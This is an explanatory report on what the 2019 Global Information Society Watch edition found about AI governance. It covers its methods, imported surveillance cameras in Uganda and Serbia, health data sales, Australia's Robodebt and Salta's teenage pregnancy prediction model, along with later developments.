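# What Global Information Society Watch 2019 found about AI governance in the Global South

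## What the 2019 edition is and how its findings were reached

Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch) is an annual report on digital technology, human rights and development. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations, publishes it and picks a new theme each year. APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2019* (2019) covers artificial intelligence (AI), mainly from the perspective of countries that buy or receive AI systems rather than design them. APC prepared the edition with ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation best known for its work on freedom of expression, and with backing from ARTICLE 19 and Sida, the Swedish government's development agency. It launched on 28 November 2019 in Berlin at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on how the internet is run. APC (2019) later reported that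 more than 20 of the authors attended.

The book opens with eight thematic reports on subjects including data governance, food sovereignty, policing, informal labour and autonomous weapons. These are followed by 40 country reports on 38 countries (Australia and India have two each) and three regional reports on Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. GISWatch (2019) limited country reports to 2,300 words in its call for proposals. The country reports close with a few "action steps", which are recommendations to the government, civil society or others in that country.

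The book has no concluding chapter or joint list of recommendations, so it contains no conclusions that all its contributors endorsed. The closest thing is an essay by the edition's editor, Alan Finlay, *Country and regional report introduction* (2019), which picks out what the 43 country and regional reports had in common. Vidushi Marda, a lawyer at ARTICLE 19, wrote a companion essay for the thematic half, GISWatch's *Introduction* (2019), whose central complaint is that a few people build AI systems and impose them on others. Readers have to compare the reports themselves to find any other shared findings. For example, Finlay discusses facial recognition in China, Brazil and Germany but does not treat the import of surveillance equipment as a theme. Readers can see that pattern by comparing the chapters on Uganda and Serbia, where both governments turned to the Chinese company Huawei for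 cameras.

Several findings recur in Global Information Society Watch 2019. A number of countries had weak data protection or none, and little independent oversight of how the state handled personal data. Governments imported surveillance technology and told the public little about it. Software made or influenced decisions about people on welfare in ways that disadvantaged the poor, as with Australia's automated debt notices and Poland's profiling of unemployed people. The people most affected by a system had seldom had any part in planning it.

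### The legal terms

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or largely determine a decision about a person, whether or not the software learns from data. Data protection law limits how companies and public bodies collect, use and share personal data, and an independent authority normally enforces it.

Several authors had the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, in mind as a model. Finlay says the reports on Rwanda, Pakistan and Jamaica present it as a template. Part of its appeal is how it handles automated decisions. In a statement from the Queensland University of Technology, QUT (2019), the law scholar Anna Huggins said the EU bans fully automated decisions with a high impact on daily life, such as raising a debt or refusing a visa, unless a human meaningfully oversees and reviews them. This slightly simplifies the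 regulation, which has exceptions, including explicit consent.

An impact assessment is a study of how a system could harm people's rights and how to prevent that harm, carried out before the system goes into use. It can be a legal duty in countries that copy the GDPR. Bojan Perkov and Petar Kalezić of SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organisation, explain in *Living under the watchful eye* that Serbia's data protection law of November 2018 requires data controllers to carry out an assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. Marda wants a broader human rights impact assessment, which was mostly a proposal in 2019. It would test a system against human rights standards in general, covering freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy.

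### How the authors worked

Authors chose their own subjects. They submitted a proposal of up to 400 words by 19 April 2019, heard back in mid-May and had to finish the report by the end of June. With some exceptions, the lead author had to live in the country concerned. The fee for a report was USD 700. These conditions suit a well-organised essay collection, and they largely explain why the reports stay close to local circumstances and why few of them rest on long investigation.

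Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. GISWatch asked applicants to state in advance the human rights, social justice or development implications they expected to find, and the advocacy they expected to recommend. The call invited positive implications too, but an applicant who expected to find little of consequence would have struggled to write a successful proposal. The authors also worked from the same template and background readings and shared ideas on a mailing list, which the organisers hoped would make the book more cohesive.

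The 2019 edition deliberately defined "AI" loosely. The call's definition included machine learning and speech recognition, but also biometrics, algorithmic decision-making of any kind and the automation of office routines. In GISWatch's Caribbean report, Deirdre Williams went further and treated AI as the manipulation of complex databases. As a result, "AI in Malawi" may refer to a drone laboratory or a national identity register. This ambiguity matters fairly little for governance, because a person who gets a wrong letter from a benefits office has much the same need for an explanation and an appeal whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced it. Alex Comninos, a co-author of one thematic report, said at the launch that within a year or two people would go back to calling much of this computing, so advocates should start from existing national laws. He added that some uses do need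 regulating as AI.

The evidence varies widely. Some authors analysed statutes. SHARE Foundation filed freedom of information requests, which the Serbian interior ministry turned down. Malavika Prasad and Vidushi Marda read public documents about a smart-toilet scheme in the Indian city of Pune and inferred how its sensors would affect the sanitation workers. Maria Korolkova's chapter on Ukraine drew on a 2018 opinion survey by two other organisations.

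The research on Colombia shows what authors could establish when officials disclosed little. In *Enthusiasm and complexity* (2019), three authors from Karisma Foundation, a Colombian civil society organisation, studied Prometea, a system the Constitutional Court had piloted to help staff sort and read the more than 2,000 petitions for protection of basic rights it receives each day. They reviewed press coverage and interviewed journalists, scholars and court workers. They found the coverage thin and enthusiastic, and had reason to doubt a widely repeated claim of a 900% improvement. The figure seemed to count the time saved in generating documents but leave out the selection of cases, the task the court needed help with. They conceded that their concerns about bias, privacy and due process were "largely speculative" because nobody would tell them how the system worked. For a later study by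 one of the three, Víctor Saavedra, Saavedra and Upegui (2021) were able to interview the court's secretary and the technical team that developed the system.

The Seychelles report, Janick Bru's *What people think of artificial intelligence in a small and remote archipelago* (2019), is among those based on the least evidence. Bru asked 14 people, in a country of about 97,000, what they knew about AI. They were students, working or retired adults, and staff of institutions such as the media and the public sector. Most of the adults did not know what the term meant, including one who worked at the front desk of a telecommunications company. All of them used Google, but only two said they knew that Google or Facebook used AI to select content and learn about users. The people from institutions all knew what AI was and wanted the government to regulate it. Bru concluded that understanding of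 AI in the country was "very limited". Fourteen conversations cannot establish this, though it may well be right. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, and Bru approached people by category, not at random.

Donald Flywell Malanga's report on Malawi, *Framing the impact of artificial intelligence on the protection of women's rights* (2019), draws on interviews with ten women, seven of whom worked in computing or studied it. Most of the ten could not name an AI project in their own country, and none had taken part in one. The sample's bias toward computing makes this finding more believable, because women outside the field, in a country where 85% of people live in rural areas, would probably not have known more. Finlay cites the Seychelles and Malawi when he writes that public awareness of AI needs work, but the evidence from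 the two countries comes from only 24 people.

Finlay's essay gives no counts. He writes of "several" reports or "a number of" authors and gives examples, so a reader can check the examples but can't tell how many reports suggested otherwise.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a problem occurs and how it comes about, so none of this matters much for those questions. The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet reported that a state health insurance agency had sold hospital patients' medical data to a life insurance company, and one such sale shows that public health records can end up with an insurer. A failure to get an answer proves less. Serge Daho and Emmanuel Bikobo could not find out how long a foreign genetics company kept patient data from a hospital in Cameroon, or whether the patients had consented. This showed a lack of transparency, but not whether anyone had misused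 the data.

The edition cannot show how common these problems are. It covers the countries from which a good proposal arrived in English by the deadline, not a sample of countries, and India has two reports because it produced so many good proposals. No one surveyed the systems within each country either. The Brazilian report is about facial recognition in schools and leaves out welfare software, but Brazil may still have had some. A theme that appears in six reports might be present in six countries or in all 38.

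### What counts as the Global South

"Global South" usually means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By that definition, 11 of the 40 country reports cover countries outside it: two on Australia and one each on Canada, Germany, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Russia, Serbia, South Korea and Ukraine.

Marda uses a different definition, which she takes from the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. He treats the South as a "metaphor for the human suffering caused by capitalism and colonialism", and for the resistance to that suffering, rather than as a place, though most of its people live in the southern hemisphere. The South in this sense also exists in Europe and North America, among people those societies exclude or silence. Santos lists undocumented immigrants, the unemployed, ethnic and religious minorities, and victims of sexism, homophobia, racism and Islamophobia.

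On this reading, an unemployed Pole whom the state categorises by algorithm belongs to the South by definition, and an Australian on benefits who receives an automated demand for money fits almost as easily. Serbia fits less neatly, because the street cameras in Belgrade film everybody. Its place in the argument depends more on Marda's account, in which companies in a few countries design AI systems that are deployed in other countries, including Serbia, with different institutions and often weaker safeguards.

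If the South includes the poor of Melbourne and Warsaw, a finding about the Global South becomes a finding about people with little power anywhere, and the term no longer identifies what is particular to poorer states, such as underfunded regulators or dependence on foreign suppliers. The edition's contributors did not use the term consistently. Finlay presents the reports from Canada, Germany, Russia, South Korea and Australia as a "counterpoint" to countries where AI was only just emerging, which puts them outside the South. At the launch, Daniel Mwesigwa, who wrote the Uganda report, said that work from a global South perspective had to begin by assuming that "we are not operating under mature, democratic systems", an assumption that fits Australia poorly.

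The objection is a good one, and it limits what the Australian and Polish cases can show. They are evidence of how an automated system can go wrong for people with little money or influence, even in a state with working courts and a free press, but not of what happens where those are missing. Marda herself gives a similar warning against treating findings about AI in one setting as settled truth in another.

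### The benefits the authors acknowledged

The edition is critical of AI, but not uniformly. Finlay calls some of the positive uses "striking", mentions health care and public administration, and singles out work against forced labour in Thailand and, in Italy, against femicide (the killing of women because they are women).

The Thai case is the better documented. In *Apprise* (2019), Hannah Thinyane and Monticha Puthawong of the United Nations University describe a phone app for the inspectors, police and charity workers who screen migrant workers for signs of exploitation. Their focus groups had found that screeners and workers often shared no language, that interviews took place within earshot of the employer, and that many screeners looked for bruises but overlooked debts or confiscated documents. Using Apprise, the worker listens through headphones to recorded questions in a familiar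 language and answers yes or no in private. The app then advises the screener what to do next. Charities had used it since March 2018 in fishing, seafood processing, manufacturing and cases of sexual exploitation. In *Negotiating Trade-Offs* (2021), Thinyane and Gallo studied a government pilot that began in mid-2019 at four port inspection centres.

Apprise was an expert system, which applied rules written by people. Thinyane and Puthawong only proposed using machine learning, to spot new patterns of exploitation as employers changed their methods. They were also describing their own project, and they do not say how many victims it had helped to identify. They do acknowledge a flaw in its privacy design. The app stores nothing that identifies a worker, so workers cannot have their answers deleted later.

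The Italian project, Femicide Storytelling, ran at the University of Turin. In APC's chapter on Italy, Giacomo Mazzone writes that it used AI to gather press and broadcast reports of violence against women and match them with social and demographic data. The researchers hoped to build a framework for predicting such crimes. Mazzone reports no test of whether it could, and news coverage may be an unreliable basis for prediction because this violence often goes unreported. He also mentions the aim of raising public awareness, which does not depend on the prediction working.

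## Weak data protection and imported surveillance systems

### Uganda's street cameras

Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act became law in February 2019, while the police were putting up cameras across Kampala. The Act was not yet in operation when Daniel Mwesigwa wrote the edition's Uganda chapter a few months later. He reported that in a first phase the police had installed 1,940 cameras in the capital, and that the government had then rushed a second phase, costing over USD 104 million, through parliament on unclear terms.

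The government justified the cameras by citing a series of killings over the years, in which gunmen on motorcycles shot several prominent Ugandans, including Muslim clerics. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov’t to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018) names two of the more recent victims, the former MP Ibrahim Abiriga and the former district police commander Muhammad Kirumira. Mwesigwa did not dispute the problem, but he wrote that high-profile killings had continued after the cameras were installed.

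Press reports such as Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019) gave a higher price for the same project than Mwesigwa did. The finance ministry told parliament in September 2018 that both phases together would cost USD 126.2 million, with USD 104 million coming from a bank loan and about USD 22 million from the government. Mwesigwa's figure is therefore the amount of the loan, not the price of the second phase. Kampala's cameras also depended on the loan. According to the official record of the debate (Parliament of Uganda, 2019), the junior interior minister, Obiga Kania, said the contractor was working slowly because the government could not pay until the loan came through. He also gave a lower camera count than Mwesigwa, saying that 1,756 of the 3,233 cameras planned for the city and its surroundings had been installed and 1,310 were working.

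Uganda's Parliament rushed its debate on a loan for CCTV cameras on 25 April 2019, although the loan request had come seven months earlier. An MP complained that members had no papers on the motion. The Deputy Speaker blamed a network fault, asked for a few printed copies and went ahead, giving each speaker three minutes. Syda Bbumba, who chaired the committee that examined the loan, said it could score the project at only 50% against the borrowing guidelines because most of the project was classified and the committee had not seen all the documents. The committee still recommended approval, but asked for a law on cameras because some people feared that the police would zoom in on their bedrooms. Parliament approved the loan the day the committee reported, according to PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019).

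Mwesigwa expected the cameras to use facial recognition but could not confirm it. In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the camera project included Huawei's facial recognition technology, and that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police get into an opposition leader's encrypted messages. Huawei denied the second claim. Mwesigwa added the report to his chapter as a postscript. The police soon confirmed that the system used facial recognition, according to Techpoint Africa's *Ugandan government partners with Huawei to install CCTV systems across the country*.

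It is less clear how much facial recognition technology Uganda bought. In January 2020 the police spokesperson, Fred Enanga, described a second phase with 2,319 camera sites but only 20 facial recognition cameras, according to Uganda Mirror (2020). That camera count may understate what the police can do, because police forces also run facial recognition software on recorded footage, as GISWatch's *AI policing of people, streets and speech* (2019) explains.

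Mwesigwa worried mainly that the state would use the system against dissidents. In November 2020, after protests over the arrest of the opposition presidential candidate Bobi Wine, the police said they were using the cameras to trace participants, although the system had been bought to catch assassins. Some of the protests were violent, so the police statement alone does not show whether the searches were abusive.

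The network has since spread beyond Kampala. In March 2025 the junior interior minister, David Muhoozi, told MPs that it covered all 19 police divisions in greater Kampala and the country's municipalities. He said the police had used footage in 6,688 investigations since 2018, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Police to roll out phase III of national CCTV system* (2025). The police wanted another USD 62 million for more cameras, body-worn cameras and data storage.

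The cameras seem to help with serious crime. General Katumba Wamala, a minister who survived a 2021 shooting that killed his daughter, told MPs in October 2026 that footage had helped identify the men now on trial (Kimathi, 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). According to police figures in allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026), 193 of 247 stolen vehicles were recovered, or 78%. Without a recovery rate from before the cameras, nobody can say how much of that is due to them.

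Uganda has bought a second imported system, a vehicle tracking scheme run by the Moscow-based Joint Stock Company Global Security under a deal worth USD 257 million. Motorists knew about the new digital number plates, but a parliamentary inquiry found that each installation also puts a tracking device with a SIM card inside the vehicle. In *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there’s no law* (2026), the digital rights group Thraets writes that no published rules set out who may search the location data, for what purpose, or how long it can be kept. The inquiry had not yet established which agencies had access. Thraets is a campaigning group, but the parliamentary committee's chair has also questioned how the company got into the police command centre.

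Campaigners often treat all of this as one surveillance apparatus. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance* describes a 2025 report in which the advocacy group Unwanted Witness argues that "smart city" cameras in Uganda, Rwanda and Zimbabwe work as mass surveillance. The article's individual case is a television journalist who twice had phones snatched by thieves and received a spyware warning from Apple. This is a reason to distrust the authorities with cameras, but it is not evidence about the cameras.

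### Belgrade's cameras

Serbian officials announced facial recognition but would not discuss the details. After senior interior officials said Huawei would supply cameras for Belgrade, SHARE Foundation sent the interior ministry freedom of information requests. Perkov and Kalezić describe the replies in the edition's Serbia chapter.

SHARE first asked about the purchase, and the ministry replied that all procurement information was "confidential". SHARE also asked where the cameras would go. The police director, Vladimir Rebić, had said on television that the police had already chosen the locations after a broad analysis of crime in the city, so SHARE requested a copy of the analysis. The ministry answered that no document contained either the analysis or the locations.

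The last request was for the data protection impact assessment. The ministry correctly replied that the new data protection law did not apply yet. The law would take effect in August 2019, and until then the ministry could install cameras without an assessment.

Huawei had been much more open. In a case study on its website, it said that it had tested nine cameras at five locations, including the ministry's headquarters and a sports arena, and had signed a partnership agreement with the ministry in 2017. The first phase then put 100 high-definition cameras in more than 60 locations. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) reports that the plan was for 1,000 cameras at 800 locations. It adds that Huawei also boasted in the case study that police in China had caught a hit-and-run suspect within three days, using images from their Serbian colleagues. The case study disappeared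 from Huawei's site shortly after SHARE published an article about it, but SHARE had saved a copy.

Gaps in the law and at the regulator made it easier for the ministry to stay silent. The data protection law left out video surveillance because the justice ministry argued that a separate law should cover it and that the GDPR had no provisions on the subject. The GDPR has no chapter on cameras, but it does require an impact assessment for large-scale monitoring of public places. By mid-2019 nobody had drafted the separate law. Rodoljub Šabić, the commissioner for freedom of information and data protection, had finished his final term in December 2018, and parliament had not replaced him when Perkov and Kalezić wrote.

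Parliament appointed Milan Marinović as commissioner that summer. The ministry eventually produced an impact assessment, but in November 2019 he found that it did not meet the law's requirements. The government then tried to give biometric surveillance a legal basis in a new police law, but withdrew the draft in 2021 and a second one in December 2022 after public opposition. The regulator and the campaigners had denied the police explicit permission to use facial recognition, but had not got the cameras removed.

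SHARE also warned that the software makes mistakes, citing a finding by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch that 95% of police facial recognition matches in the United Kingdom had been wrong. Feldstein, however, cites US government tests in which the failure rate of face-search software fell from 4% to 0.2% between 2014 and 2018. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are wanted, and the software recognises all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will raise about 100 false alerts and ten true ones, so about 91% of its matches will be wrong. Better software reduces the problem, but police who scan everyone to find a few people will still stop many innocent people.

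### Health records in Cameroon and South Korea

Cameras are the most visible case, but the edition also documents weak data protection in health care, where most people would welcome the technology. The Bonassama district hospital in Douala, Cameroon, sends patients' genetic data to Sophia Genetics, a company based in Lausanne and Boston whose software helps diagnose cancers and other diseases. Daho and Bikobo interviewed the hospital's head and some of its nurses, but could not settle the questions of consent and storage or find out whether patients could see, correct or delete their data.

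The state had no part in the contract between the hospital and the company. Cameroon's 2010 cybersecurity law made violating privacy a crime, but the country had no general data protection law until December 2024. A criminal penalty does little to help patients who don't know where their data went. Probably few patients were affected, since the tests cost between USD 499 and USD 1,288 and the average monthly wage was USD 173.

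South Korea has had a general data protection law since 2011, but in 2015 the state-run Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service sold the medical data of 1.1 million hospital patients to KB Life Insurance for research on insurance products. It had also sold data on elderly patients to Samsung Life in 2011. It asked no patients for consent, arguing that it didn't need to because the data was no longer personal once it had deleted or encrypted names and resident registration numbers.

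This argument depends on the difference between pseudonymised and anonymised data. A hospital pseudonymises a record when it replaces the patient's name with a code. Anyone who has the key, or who can match the age, district and dates of treatment with another database, may still be able to identify the patient, so the GDPR still treats the record as personal data. Anonymised data, such as the number of people with diabetes in a province, cannot be used to identify an individual, and data protection law does not cover it.

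In a related Korean case, the Korea Pharmaceutical Information Center, which supplied pharmacies with software for insurance claims, sold the details of 4.7 billion prescriptions to the data company IMS Health Korea between 2011 and 2014 for KRW 1.6 billion (about USD 1.4 million). IMS said the data was no longer personal because the registration numbers were encrypted, but Latanya Sweeney and Ji Su Yoo of Harvard University later showed that the encryption was easy to reverse.

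In 2019, Jinbonet worried that amendments proposed by the government would weaken the law by letting companies use and share pseudonymised data without consent for "scientific research", a term that included commercial research. Jinbonet acknowledged that the GDPR also loosens its rules for research, but pointed out that, unlike the Korean bill, the GDPR requires researchers to use anonymised data where that is enough. The National Assembly passed the amendments in January 2020. Jinbonet had also asked for a stronger regulator, and the amendments made the data protection commission, which had lacked enforcement powers, a central government agency.

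### Who sells surveillance technology, and to whom

The Ugandan and Serbian chapters could suggest that China exports surveillance to countries with weak institutions. Steven Feldstein's September 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, allows a wider check. Feldstein looked for public evidence that governments in 176 countries were using any of three kinds of AI surveillance: smart city or "safe city" platforms, facial recognition and smart policing. One full-time researcher and some volunteers reviewed news reports, company documents and other published material, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They ranked sources by reliability and accepted blogs and similar material only when other sources corroborated them.

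The index found such technology in 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, supplied 14. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11, Palantir with nine and Cisco with six. These totals overlap because governments often buy from several sellers. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought from Huawei, Britain's BAE and NEC.

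The edition was therefore right that governments import much of this equipment and that Huawei is important. But governments outside the Global South import it too. Marseille bought a camera network from the Chinese company ZTE, and Huawei gave one to the French town of Valenciennes as a showcase. Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies, and 37% of closed autocracies. Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* explains that these categories come from averaging three existing democracy ratings. The researchers found AI surveillance in fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

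Part of the gap between democracies and autocracies may come from the method. Researchers who rely on published sources will find more in countries with a free press and open procurement. Some companies advertise their projects and others hide them, which also skews the results. The index records only whether a technology is present, so a city with a handful of cameras counts the same as a national network. Feldstein quotes a Thai expert who said that the "smart city" in Phuket turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists.

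The index's most important limit for the edition's argument is that it does not separate lawful surveillance from abuse. Feldstein argues that whether a government will use the technology for repression depends most on the quality of the country's governance. This is plausible and fits the edition's emphasis on oversight, but it cannot be tested with his data.

He also says that Chinese sales often come with soft loans, and lists Uganda among the countries where this matters most. The parliamentary record contradicts him on the police cameras. Uganda borrowed the money under English law from a group of lenders led by Standard Chartered, a British bank, on terms that the committee called "highly non-concessional". David Bahati, the finance minister's deputy, explained that the World Bank and the EXIM Bank did not finance projects of this kind. A Chinese company sold the cameras, but export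 rules aimed only at China would not cover the commercial lenders who financed the sale, or the Russian vehicle trackers.

### More laws, uneven enforcement

The edition's complaint about missing data privacy laws is much less true now, on paper. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who keeps the best-known count, listed 132 countries with such laws at the start of 2019 and about 170 by early 2025. Kenya's bill was still before parliament when the edition was being written, and it became law in November 2019.

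Some of the new regulators have acted against companies. The edition's Kenya chapter described phone-based lenders that shamed late payers by calling their contacts. In 2023 Kenya's data commissioner fined one such lender, Mulla Pride, nearly KES 3 million (about USD 20,000) for doing this. In July 2025 Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office ruled that Google had broken the law by failing to register with the office, and ordered it to register.

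Examples of regulators restraining their own country's police are harder to find. Serbia's commissioner came closest, by issuing a negative opinion on an impact assessment. Uganda now has an office to enforce its 2019 Act, but Thraets found no evidence in the vehicle tracking hearings that anyone had consulted the office or produced an impact assessment before the system went live. In 2019, Ugandan MPs asked for a law covering the installation and use of cameras. In March 2025, Muhoozi told MPs that the country still had no legal rules for private cameras or for sharing their footage with the police.

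## Automated decisions about welfare in Australia, Argentina and Poland

### Robodebt

Between November 2016 and March 2017, the Australian government sent 230,000 letters telling current and former welfare recipients to prove that they did not owe it money. Officials called the programme the Online Compliance Intervention, but it became known as Robodebt. Monique Mann of Deakin University describes it in GISWatch's *Social (in)security and social (in)justice*.

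People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, while the tax office held a figure for each person's annual earnings. When the two did not seem to match, the department's software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

A worker might earn AUD 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, lose the job, and correctly report no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. The year's earnings of AUD 26,000 average AUD 1,000 a fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above AUD 100 a fortnight, the department would claim an overpayment of AUD 450 a fortnight, or AUD 5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The 10% recovery fee that it added to debts would bring the bill to AUD 6,435, though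 the worker owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but not for people in casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year.

The department left recipients to find the mistake. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whom Mann quotes, pointed out that the law required the department to prove a debt from fortnightly data. In practice it pursued anyone who could not disprove one. The claims went back up to six years, although the agency had told people to keep their records for six months. The letters did not explain the calculation or mention that it might be wrong. In 2016–17, 55 million calls to Centrelink went unanswered. Some people paid because disputing the debt was too hard, and others because they assumed the government would not make such a mistake.

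Mann cites an estimate that 20–40% of the letters were wrong. She also gives a rate of about 20,000 notices a week. That must have been a peak, since five months at that rate would have produced over 400,000 notices.

The government argued that overpayments were real and that staff could check only a small share of the discrepancies by hand. It forecast savings of AUD 1.7 billion over five years, and later AUD 3.7 billion over four. In the first half of the 2016–17 financial year, it recovered AUD 24 million of the AUD 300 million it sought. The department went on to spend AUD 375 million on the programme, according to a press report that Mann cites.

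Nobody consulted welfare recipients or community groups before the system's launch. Volunteers led by Lyndsey Jackson, the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, responded with #NotMyDebt, a campaign that advised people how to dispute debts and published almost 900 anonymous accounts of false ones. Speaking under one's own name was risky because the department had given the media the welfare history of a person who complained online. The campaign helped bring about a Senate inquiry, which recommended suspending the system in 2017, but the government kept it running.

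### What happened after 2019

A court case ended the practice. On 27 November 2019, the day before the GISWatch edition launched, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. It had already stopped relying on averaging alone. In a later class action, the court found that the government had used averaging to claim at least AUD 1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected AUD 751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid AUD 112 million in a 2021 settlement.

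These rulings make the estimate of 20–40% look too low, because it counted only letters to people who did not owe the money. The department could not lawfully claim a debt based on averaging alone, even when the amount was right.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would probably be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. She also found that the proposal that went to cabinet left out this warning. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after learning of their alleged debts.

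Evidence from the commission allowed the claimants to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another AUD 475 million in compensation. The court approved the settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than AUD 2.4 billion. The two compensation payments come to AUD 587 million, so most of the total must be the cancelled and refunded debts.

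About 125,000 people are due to share the new money (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). An even split would give each person AUD 3,800. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law to keep the payments from reducing anyone's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). By then, the company that financed the lawsuit was appealing over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

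Reform of automated decisions has been slower than compensation. The commission wanted a legal framework that would give people affected by such decisions a plain-language explanation and a clear way to seek review, and let outside experts examine the rules built into the software. The government accepted this in principle in November 2023, but in mid-2026 it was still only moving towards legislation, under the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Under a narrower change, from 10 December 2026 federal agencies and many companies will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. Such a disclosure would have told someone who received a Robodebt notice that software was involved, but not how it had calculated the debt.

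### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

Officials in Salta, a largely rural province in northern Argentina, used a Microsoft machine-learning system to try to predict which girls would become pregnant. *Decolonising AI* (2019), one of the edition's thematic reports, opens with this system. It was written by the consultant Paz Peña and Joana Varon, who runs the Brazilian group Coding Rights. The province's Ministry of Early Childhood held data on 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and disabilities, and whether their homes had hot water. In April 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could predict five or six years ahead, with name and address, which girl was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy.

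In 2017, mothers under 19 accounted for more than 18% of the province's registered births, or 4,914 children, according to Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider (2023) in *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding*. Officials argued that they could prevent pregnancies if they knew which families to visit. The ministry's technology coordinator, Pablo Abeleira, claimed a precision of nearly 90% in a pilot.

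The data came from a survey of poor districts in the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. Heads of households consented on the girls' behalf. Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023), in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*, report that Abeleira opened a pregnant 16-year-old's record at random while demonstrating the ministry's wider platform to a journalist. The record covered her medical treatment, her schooling and the water she drank.

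In July 2018 the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires published a critique, which appears in English as the AI Incident Database's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019). The laboratory made three objections, based on a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted online.

The first was about how the developer had tested the model. Developers normally train a model on some of the records and check its predictions on the rest. Far fewer girls in the data had been pregnant than not, so the developer balanced the groups with a technique called SMOTE, which creates artificial records that differ slightly from real ones. The developer did this before dividing the data, so near-copies of the same girl's record ended up in both the training set and the test set.

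Suppose, for example, that SMOTE turns each pregnant girl's record into nine similar ones, and the developer then sets aside a random 30% of all records for testing. If one of the nine is in the test set, the chance that the other eight are all there too is 0.3 to the power of eight, or about 1 in 15,000. The training set will therefore almost always contain a near-copy of that record, so the model can score well by memorising. As the laboratory pointed out, a model given only the girls' names could pass such a test, although names would not help it make predictions about a new girl. The developers claimed that 98.2% of predictions were correct, according to a WIRED article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The laboratory concluded that nobody could know the true figure. The usual remedy is to split the data first and apply SMOTE only to the training set.

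Its second objection was that the survey answers were unreliable. Families often hide teenage pregnancies, and some of these pregnancies end in secret abortions. Abortion was illegal in most circumstances in Argentina until December 2020, and better-off families had more access to safe abortion. A model trained on such answers would partly predict which families report pregnancies, and could overstate the risk among the poor.

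The third objection would have applied even if the answers had been honest and the test proper. The survey recorded a girl's circumstances at the same time as it recorded whether she was or had been pregnant. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the developers needed information from five years before it. Some of the data they used may even have been a result of the pregnancy, such as the number of people in the house, which rises when a baby is born.

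The ministry had no clear plan for the girls on its list either. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) reports that the official in charge, asked whether the programme would include sex education and contraceptives, said only that his team passed the results to the relevant departments. The data included no boys or men and no information about contraception or sexual violence.

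Peña and Varon see a political purpose behind this. Urtubey, who opposed legalising abortion, made his claim while Congress was debating it, and the ministry worked with CONIN, a charity whose founder campaigned against abortion and condoms. Peña and Varon argue that a promise to predict pregnancies gave opponents of legalisation an excuse to call abortion laws unnecessary. The governor may well have used the system this way, but officials are less likely to have built it for that purpose, because the province began the survey two years before the debate.

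### How far the Salta system spread

Peña and Varon wrote in 2019 that the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Chaco and Tierra del Fuego were also deploying the system, and that La Guajira in Colombia had implemented it. Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, described the same places as still negotiating with Salta. These places may also have wanted different parts of the system. In May 2016, before the survey behind the pregnancy model was complete, Salta's government announced that Tierra del Fuego was using its platform. Tierra del Fuego had probably adopted the system for recording and sharing family data, without the predictions.

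The best evidence of spread comes from Brazil. For *Not My AI* (2022), a study for the Feminist Internet Research Network, Peña and Varon obtained a September 2019 agreement between Microsoft and Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship. The agreement cited the experience gained in Salta and provided for a six-month trial to detect "social vulnerability" among families in an early childhood programme. It involved no payment, and Microsoft accepted no liability for harm. When Peña and Varon asked for the results, the ministry said it had no information on the margin of error and was not using the technology.

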